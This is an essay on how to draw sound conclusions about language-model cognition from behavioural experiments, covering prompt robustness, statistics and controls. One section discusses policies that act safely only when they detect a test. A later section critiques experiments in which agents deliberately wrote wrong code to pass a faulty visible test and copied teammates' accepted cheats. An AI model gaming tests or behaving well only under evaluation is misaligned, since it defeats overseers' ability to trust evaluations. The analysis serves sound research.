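In 2024, Anthropic researchers found a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that became active when the input described the Golden Gate Bridge in any of many languages or showed a picture of it. The feature reached its highest levels only for that bridge. When the researchers forced it to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model claimed to be the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz use this case to illustrate two proposed conditions for a genuine representation. The feature has to help cause the model's behaviour concerning the bridge,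 and the model has to use the feature in a way that explains its successes. Forcing the feature so far outside its normal range is better evidence for the first condition than for the second.

A system can also represent a bridge without believing anything about it. The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Benjamin Levinstein argued in 2024 that language models meet important conditions from several theories of representation. But they found the evidence inconclusive on whether models have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. An internal state counts as a belief partly because of what it leads the system to do, so representationalists need behavioural evidence too.

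David Chalmers combined the two kinds of evidence in a 2025 proposal for "propositional interpretability". It aims to explain AI systems in terms of attitudes to propositions, such as believing that the bridge is open or giving that a probability of 70%. Ideally, it would produce a running record of a system's relevant attitudes, which he calls "thought logging". Current methods fall well short. A list of active features might include "bridge" and "open" without showing whether the model believes the bridge is open, is only considering whether it is, or accepts it for the sake of a story. Researchers would have to check an entry in the log by seeing whether it helped to predict what the model did next.

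### Matching human choices with a lookup

Recent critics of Centaur have tried to show in practice that similar behaviour can come from dissimilar processes. Centaur is a version of Llama 3.1 70B that its developers trained on more than ten million human choices from 160 psychology experiments. It predicts human choices well, and its developers present it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues, 2026) accuses them of the "ascription fallacy" of treating human-level performance as evidence of human-like computation.

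Da Pelo and colleagues' main test used a game in which a player picks one of two spaceships, usually lands on the planet that ship favours, and then picks an alien who may hand over treasure. The chance of treasure changes slowly over time. They scored each system by its average surprisal on the choices people made. Centaur's published score corresponds to a typical probability of 60% for each of those choices, and the best of the five comparison systems reached 58%. Guessing between two options would give 50%.

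The comparison systems were other language models, including GPT-5.1 and Llama 4 Maverick, and whether they have any cognition is part of what is in dispute. If they clearly had none, this would be a working example of Block's argument. They also had access to a file showing which aliens would give treasure on the current trial, which human players couldn't know in advance. When the researchers removed this information, the two systems they retested fell to 51% and 50%.

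The experiment therefore shows something different from what the paper emphasises. A lookup can score close to Centaur, so the score alone reveals little about mechanism. But one further behavioural test, removing the file, showed how much these systems depended on the lookup.

Da Pelo and colleagues also compared Centaur's design with four features that psychological theories attribute to human players: learning gradually from each reward, planning with the odds of reaching each planet, keeping information in memory between steps, and having limited memory. They credited Centaur only with keeping information in memory. On scales from 0 to 1, it scored 0.96 for matching human performance and 0.17 for structure. The structural score is questionable because they inferred from the model's architecture, without examining its activations, that it doesn't explicitly represent those odds. If the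 score is right, it gives reason to doubt that Centaur explains how people play the game. But as with Block's Martians, working differently from people doesn't show that Centaur lacks cognition.

### Two policies that pass the same test

A more general argument doesn't depend on any particular model. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, asks when tests can identify a system's policy, meaning the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The result rests on three assumptions:

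- Evaluators see the system's behaviour in only a finite set of situations.
- The possible policies include some that respond to signs of being in a test.
- At least two possible policies agree in every tested situation and differ somewhere else.

So evaluators cannot distinguish the two policies with any test restricted to those situations, however often they repeat it. The proof is short because it relies almost entirely on the third assumption. The second assumption explains why such pairs are a realistic worry for language models, which can often recognise tests.

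Santos-Grueiro illustrates the problem with a simulated agent that must cross a grid containing deadly lava. Blue guardrails mark the safe bridge in every test, but only half the time after deployment. Policy A always avoids the lava. Policy B does so when it detects guardrails, and otherwise takes a risky shortcut. In 100,000 test runs, A failed 0.009% of the time and B 0.008%. In deployment, A failed 0.024% of the time and B 48.4%.

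The 100,000 test runs barely change the odds between A and B. Suppose an evaluator then watches ten deployment runs and sees no failures. Policy A would produce this result 99.8% of the time, and policy B only 0.13% of the time (0.516¹⁰), so these ten runs favour A by about 740 to 1.

The evaluator has to think of removing the guardrails, and even then other policies will always fit the results. One might avoid the lava on every grid of the size tested but take shortcuts on larger ones. All science has this limitation. No finite set of measurements rules out a law of gravity that changes next week, but physicists don't take that law seriously because nothing else they know makes it likely. Similarly, a policy that fits the results deserves attention if training could plausibly have produced it. Training could plausibly produce a policy that behaves well only when tested, so that possibility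 deserves attention.

Santos-Grueiro also derives a limit on how badly tests can mislead. Let V be the largest possible difference between testing and deployment in how often the system does any particular thing, and let I be the amount of information that its observations give about which of the two it is in. If the two are equally likely beforehand, then

V ≤ √(2I)

with I measured in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). If the observations carry 0.005 nats of information, no behaviour can be more than 10 percentage points more common in one setting than in the other. If they reveal the setting completely, I is ln 2, or 0.69, and the formula imposes no limit at all. Tests that closely resemble ordinary use are therefore more informative. The limit applies to averages, however, so a dangerous response to one rare request could still escape notice.

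Unlike Block's argument, this result applies to claims about capacity. Researchers can establish how a model behaves across the situations they sample, but they need an additional reason to conclude that the pattern holds elsewhere. The result applies to claims about mechanism for the same reason.

### Choosing between explanations

Behavioural evidence never rules out every rival explanation, so researchers have to decide which of the remaining explanations is best. *Deflating Deflationism* examines two common arguments that the best explanation of a model's behaviour never involves a mind.

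One argument is that if a model passes a test of some ability but fails a slightly altered version, we should become less confident that it has the ability. The paper accepts this in principle but points out that people have odd failures too. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many people answer "two" without noticing that it was Noah, and early language models did the same. We don't conclude that people can't reason, because they are reacting too quickly to a familiar question, and a model may be doing something similar.

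The other argument is that we don't need beliefs or reasoning to explain a model's output, because the model is only predicting the next token. This works only if the two explanations compete, and often they don't. A neuroscientist can explain someone's decision by the firing of neurons without showing that the person had no reasons. Likewise, a model may well have to reason to predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is".

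Next-token prediction is also too general to explain much. It is consistent with both passing and failing an altered Sally-Anne story, so neither result can count for or against it. The hypothesis that the model just names the object's original place is a much better rival, because true-belief stories can test it against the hypothesis that the model tracks what characters know. Each experiment that separates two such hypotheses can eliminate one, or at least make it much less likely. Prompting can therefore make steady progress on capacity claims and on coarse claims about mechanism, even though it never narrows the possibilities to one.

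*Deflating Deflationism* then defends what it calls modest inflationism. If a plausible theory of belief makes few demands and a model meets them, we may say the model has beliefs in that sense. This seems right as long as researchers say which theory they mean. The paper's example of an undemanding theory is Fodor's, which requires an internal state with the right causal role, and behaviour is only indirect evidence of such a state.

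The paper's claims about consciousness are more cautious, and Bayes' rule explains why. A model trained on many human descriptions of pain would probably produce similar descriptions whether or not it felt anything, so both hypotheses predict nearly the same text. Collecting more of these descriptions would hardly change the odds that the model feels pain. Descriptions from a model whose training text contained nothing about feelings would be more informative, because that model couldn't have copied them.

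## What separates a robust finding from an artefact of phrasing?

There is little point in choosing between explanations of a result that disappears when someone rewords the prompt. A finding is robust if it survives the changes that shouldn't matter if the claim is true. Which changes those are depends on the claim. For example, a paraphrase can refute the claim that a model has a certain bias, but not a report of what one model did with one prompt.

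In *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, Lin (2025) asks for more evidence as claims become more ambitious. Researchers who use a model to label texts need to show that its labels are accurate. Those who claim that a model works like a human mind also need to intervene on its internal components. The tests below follow the same principle, and a study only has to pass those relevant to its claim.

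| Test | Explanation it helps to rule out | What it mainly supports |
|---|---|---|
| The effect holds on average over a sample of wordings | A quirk of one prompt | Regularity claims |
| It appears between minimal pairs | Some other difference between the prompts | Claims about what an answer depends on |
| It appears on items absent from the training data | Memorised answers | Capacity claims |
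| It survives a control on which a rival explanation predicts something else | A shortcut | Capacity and mechanism claims |
| It appears under more than one scoring method | A fault in the scoring | Regularity claims |
| It appears in several models, with versions recorded | A quirk of one model | Claims about models in general |
| People and models get equal instructions | An unfair comparison | Comparisons with people |
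| Researchers fixed the analysis in advance | Selective reporting | Every kind of claim |
| It correctly predicts behaviour in a new task | A habit specific to one test | Capacity and mental-state claims |
| Changing activations has the predicted effect | A different internal process | Mechanism claims |

### How many wordings are enough?

In a hypothetical example, telling a model a user's age lowers its accuracy by 8 percentage points on average over all reasonable wordings, and the effect varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the effects follow a bell curve, about one wording in five will make the model look more accurate when it is told the age.

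A researcher who tests k wordings, with n pairs of replies to each (one reply with the age and one without), will estimate the average effect with this standard error:

standard error = √(σ²/k + s²/(kn))

Here σ is the standard deviation between wordings, and s is the random variation in a single pair of replies, which is about 71 points for a model that is right half the time. Collecting more replies shrinks only the second term, so with one wording the standard error never falls below 10 points. With 20 wordings and many replies to each, it falls to about 2.2 points. An observed average of 8 would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 3 to 13. With only five wordings, the interval would include zero.

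Testing more wordings needn't require more replies. The standard error is 12.2 points with 100 pairs of replies to one wording, but 7.4 points with five pairs to each of 20 wordings.

Statisticians call wording a random factor when a study uses some wordings to draw conclusions about a larger set. An ordinary significance test on 10,000 pairs of replies to one wording would ignore the variation between wordings and give a standard error of 0.7 points. That is correct for that one wording but much too small for a claim about the effect of mentioning age across wordings.

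*Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* (2026) warns that researchers who collect only one reply per prompt can't separate the prompt's effect from random variation in sampling, so they may attribute chance differences to the wording.

### The questions are a sample too

In 1973 the psychologist Herbert Clark called this problem the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". *Can We Count on LLMs?* (2024) repeats his example of a psychologist who wants to know whether people do a task better with nouns than with verbs. The psychologist tests a few of each, finds a difference and reports it as a result about nouns and verbs in general. Another psychologist who picked different words might find no difference.

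In GSM-Symbolic, Mirzadeh and colleagues took 100 school mathematics problems from a public benchmark and wrote 50 new versions of each, with different names and numbers. The models did worse on the new versions, which they took as a sign that models don't reason properly. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) repeated the test on 20 of the models, treating the 100 problems as a random factor in their analysis, and found a statistically significant change in only eight.

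The other 12 models may also have done slightly worse on one of the sets, because 100 problems may be too few to detect a small drop. If no model had been affected, we would expect about one of the 20 to show a significant drop by chance. Eight did, which suggests that the effect is real for some of them but isn't enough to support a claim about language models in general.

The new versions also contained larger numbers. Once Długosz and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect was no longer significant in four of the eight models. They then had the models write short programs to do the arithmetic. One small model, phi-2, no longer did significantly worse on the new versions, which suggests that it had more trouble with arithmetic than with working out what to calculate. For two other models, memorised patterns remained the best explanation. New items protect against memorisation but can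 differ from the old ones in other ways, so researchers have to check that they are equally difficult.

### What counts as the same prompt?

To sample wordings, researchers need to decide which prompts mean the same thing. They can only judge this relative to a claim, because no two prompts are equivalent in every respect to a system trained to predict text. Even a comma carries some information about who wrote it. The two prompts should match on everything that ought to affect the answer if the claim is true. This is fairly easy to check for a sum and much harder for a description of someone's personality.

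It is easy to mistake a failure of understanding for sensitivity to phrasing. Lin's signs that measurements of models are unstable include a false-belief story on which GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.5% to 0% when an object was *on* a box instead of *in* it. But an object on a box is in plain view, so the change alters what the character should believe. The two stories are a minimal pair, and a model that understood them should answer differently. The failure is evidence against the model's ability to solve such stories, not evidence that paraphrasing affects its answers.

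The check in *When Protection Overrides Consequences* shows what a careful paraphrase test involves. The underlying study found that models often attend first to a person or animal in little danger, such as a dog in a waterproof coat, and leave an object to be damaged. To test whether this depended on the wording, the researchers had Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrite each of their 285 prompts once. Two other models then compared each rewrite with its original, and the researchers dropped 23 that either judge had faulted. They also read 50 of the rewrites themselves and found no changes of meaning. They then gave the remaining 262 to four of their nine models:

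| Model | Chose the person or animal, original → rewrite | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.7% → 11.7% | −3.0 (−6.3 to +0.3) |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 17.4% → 19.5% | +2.1 (−4.8 to +9.1) |
| Kimi K3 | 16.7% → 15.7% | −1.1 (−5.6 to +3.8) |
| Jev 1.13 | 78.6% → 73.0% | −5.6 (−22.3 to +9.8) |

All four intervals include zero, so the researchers found no reliable change. But the data for Jev are also compatible with a drop of 22 points, which would be a large effect of wording.

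That interval is wide because the researchers took into account that their prompts were not independent. The 262 prompts came from only 34 physical situations, and many differed only in the breed of dog or the age of the person. Jev gave 1,048 answers to each set of prompts. If the researchers had treated those answers as independent, the interval would have been about −9 to −2, and they would have reported that rewording significantly changed Jev's choices.

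The check is evidence that the overall tendency, at least in the three models with narrower intervals, didn't depend heavily on the researchers' original wording. But each prompt had only one rewrite, which isn't enough to measure how much a model's answer to a particular situation varies with wording. The rewriting instructions also kept the two possible actions in their original order, so any effect of order would have remained.

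### Controls that can embarrass the favoured explanation

Testing a model with several wordings can't reveal a shortcut that works with all of them. In *Toward best research practices in AI Psychology*, Ivanova (2023) describes the Winograd Schema Challenge, which uses minimal pairs to test everyday knowledge. In one pair, a trophy doesn't fit into a suitcase because "it" is too small or too large, and the model has to work out what "it" refers to. By 2020, models were right more than 90% of the time.

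Some of the items were easier than they looked. If a racecar passes a school bus because "it" was going so fast, a model can pick the racecar because "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. Elazar and colleagues therefore deleted the first half of each sentence, which left too little information to determine the answer. Models relying on knowledge of the situation should then have scored at chance, but the models tested still scored above it.

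The same kind of control can expose a false success or a false failure. In a faux pas test, a character says something hurtful without knowing a key fact, and the researcher asks whether the character knew it. As Lin recounts, Strachan and colleagues found that LLaMA2-70B passed this test but did not distinguish stories implying that the character knew from neutral ones, so it seems to have attributed ignorance to every character. GPT-4 failed when asked whether the character knew, but succeeded when asked whether the character *more likely* knew or didn't. It apparently inferred the right answer but did not state it definitely.

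The study of dogs and watercolours had two controls of this type. One replaced the person or animal with a sturdy object, and the other put them in real danger. In both, every model chose the side facing the greater harm at least 85% of the time. Jev, which had chosen the person or animal in 79% of the original cases, made no mistakes in either control. This is strong evidence against the idea that it always prefers living things or can't compare risks at all, although each control had only ten prompts. The gaslight control in research on introspection followed the same logic. It suggested a thought in the prompt instead of injecting it.

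### Measuring models and people fairly

Researchers who compare models with people also need a rule for translating a model's output into a human measure, which Shah and colleagues call a linking hypothesis. For a reasoning puzzle, a researcher might compare the model's answers with people's answers, or the surprisal of the correct answer with how long people take to find it. Some researchers compare people's response times with the length of a model's chain of thought, which assumes that more text means more effort. Each choice is an assumption about how the model resembles a person, so Shah and colleagues recommend trying several. Measuring plain accuracy also involves a choice of this kind. In some experiments, Hua and colleagues read whole replies instead of ranking answer letters.

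Instructions can also bias a comparison between models and people. Ivanova, citing work by Andrew Lampinen on nested grammatical structures, advises researchers to test both under the same conditions by default. If people get instructions, the model should get them too, and if people can do a task without practice, a model with human-level ability should be able to as well. Researchers should explain any departure from this default.

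It is hard to test people and models under equal conditions. A person who completes 32 sentences in one session remembers the earlier ones. A model's input includes them only if the researcher keeps them in the same conversation, and they may then influence its answers. *MacBehaviour* (Duan, Li and Cai, 2024), a software package for such experiments, offers both designs because researchers have used both, often without reporting which. The same instructions may also hinder a small model more than an adult. It therefore seems best to run one version with identical conditions and another adapted to the model, and to report both.

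The choice of items matters too. In the protection study, four people rated all 285 prompts and never chose the person or animal, while every model sometimes did. But the reviewers who had approved the situations beforehand were also asked which side they would deal with first, and the researchers also used their answers to screen the situations. This made situations that divide people less likely to be included, which may have exaggerated the contrast with the models.

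### Plans and predictions

Registering an analysis in advance is awkward when researchers have to try out prompts before they know which ones work. Lin suggests registering twice, once before developing the prompts and again before the main experiment. In the second registration, researchers should name the few comparisons they will use to answer the question. They can still explore others, as long as they label them as exploratory.

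A correct prediction about a new task is harder to get by luck, but it needs a baseline. Larger models do better at almost everything, so scores on one test will usually predict scores on another, even if the tests have nothing else in common. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* found that standard statistical methods for extracting abilities from benchmark scores tended to recover a proxy for model size. A method that separated size from ability predicted scores on unseen benchmarks more accurately. A test of reasoning should therefore predict performance on new reasoning tasks better than parameter count does.

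### Seventeen experiments on cheating

We can apply the whole list to Vaid (2026), *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*. Vaid gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer. An honest agent would fail that test or report it, while a cheating agent would break the instructions by deliberately writing code that produced the wrong answer. In most experiments, agents could open a file of their teammates' earlier submissions, which software had labelled "accepted" if they passed the visible tests.

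When the file contained a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. Measured against the ten tests, the 17 experiments do well on some points and poorly on others:

| Test | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sample of wordings | Not met | No listed condition merely rewords the rule or the label |
| Minimal pairs | Met | Agents saw the same cheat with different labels |
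| New items | Partly met | The problems come from an existing benchmark, but remembering a correct solution doesn't help an agent pass the faulty test |
| Rival explanations | Partly met | The controls show that both the label and the code matter |
| Scoring | Mostly met | A program flagged cheats, and readers who didn't know the condition checked them, but the readers were language models |
| Several models | Partly met | The main effect appeared in five OpenAI models and two small open ones, but not in Claude Opus 5.5 |
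| Equal instructions for people | Not tested | There were no human participants |
| Analysis fixed in advance | Met | Vaid wrote a protocol before each experiment, though in the project's own repository |
| New task | Partly met | Cheating carried over to a new problem within a conversation, but hardly at all through written notes |
| Change to activations | Not met | Vaid read activations in one small model but didn't alter them |

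The lack of paraphrases matters less here than it would for an effect of 8 points. In a controlled comparison, adding one accepted cheat to the file raised cheating from 44% to 96% in the main model, gpt-5.6-luna, and from 9% to 86% in gpt-4.1. Only a very large effect of wording could overturn that result. But one sentence about grading greatly increased cheating even when there was no cheat to copy. When the prompt stated that software accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated (the 44% above), compared with 4 of 68 given an empty file and no such sentence. The size of the effect therefore probably depends on how the rest of the prompt describes the rules.

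The largest experiments have a less obvious weakness, which is that they test many agents on few problems. Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents, each containing one planted cheater, and reports that cheating spread from neighbour to neighbour. On one problem, the share of agents who cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. On the only other problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, counting each agent once per round. This is Clark's fallacy again, because two problems are too few to show how often cheating would spread in such a network, even with thousands of agents.

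Vaid interprets the results mainly as social influence, in which agents take the accepted cheat as a sign of what the group tolerates. The labels clearly matter, since copying fell from 96% to 68% when the file also reported that an audit had overturned the acceptance. But 68% is still high, which suggests agents were also copying a method that worked. When the file presented the accepted cheat as the agent's *own* earlier attempt, 72 of 84 agents copied it, compared with all 84 when it came from a teammate. If the influence were mostly social, we would expect a bigger difference.

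The probe adds little evidence. On a scale from 0 (working alone) to 1 (being told that cheating is permitted), the activations of Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.49 after an accepted cheat and 0.35 after an unlabelled one, with overlapping confidence intervals. A researcher could test the explanation by removing the "permitted" signal from the activations and checking whether the model stops copying.

The experiments therefore show a strong pattern in several OpenAI models on this kind of programming task, but they are weaker evidence about AI agents in general. Five of the six commercial models were from OpenAI, and the sixth, Claude Opus 5.5, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. That result doesn't show that Claude models in general resist copying cheats, because Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than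 GPT-5.5 did.

### When the model changes or disappears

Repeating these experiments requires the same models, but companies update or withdraw their models. Lin cites a study that found substantial differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 on several tasks. Users of a chat website often can't tell which version they are using. Researchers who use a programming interface can usually request a dated version, but only for as long as the company offers it. Even with the temperature at zero, the same version can give different replies to the same prompt because of rounding and changes to the provider's hardware or software.

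Once a model is no longer available, other researchers can still check part of the work if the original team kept the exact prompts, complete replies, settings and dates. They can rescore the replies and redo the statistics with wording and questions as random factors. But they can't test new paraphrases or controls on the original model, and a newer model is no substitute because it may behave differently.

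Ivanova considers whether researchers should stop testing closed models, since nobody outside the company can examine the training data or guarantee that the model will remain available. Ivanova expects them to continue, because closed models are often the most capable and most widely used, but suggests prioritising open models in basic research on cognition.

Researchers can often do both by also running their most important comparison on an open-weight model. Vaid did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B, though both models gave single replies, while the other agents worked with tools. If an effect appears in an open model, anyone can keep testing it with new wordings and controls, and can also alter the model's activations. If it appears only in a closed model, researchers should run as many of the controls as they can while the model is still available.
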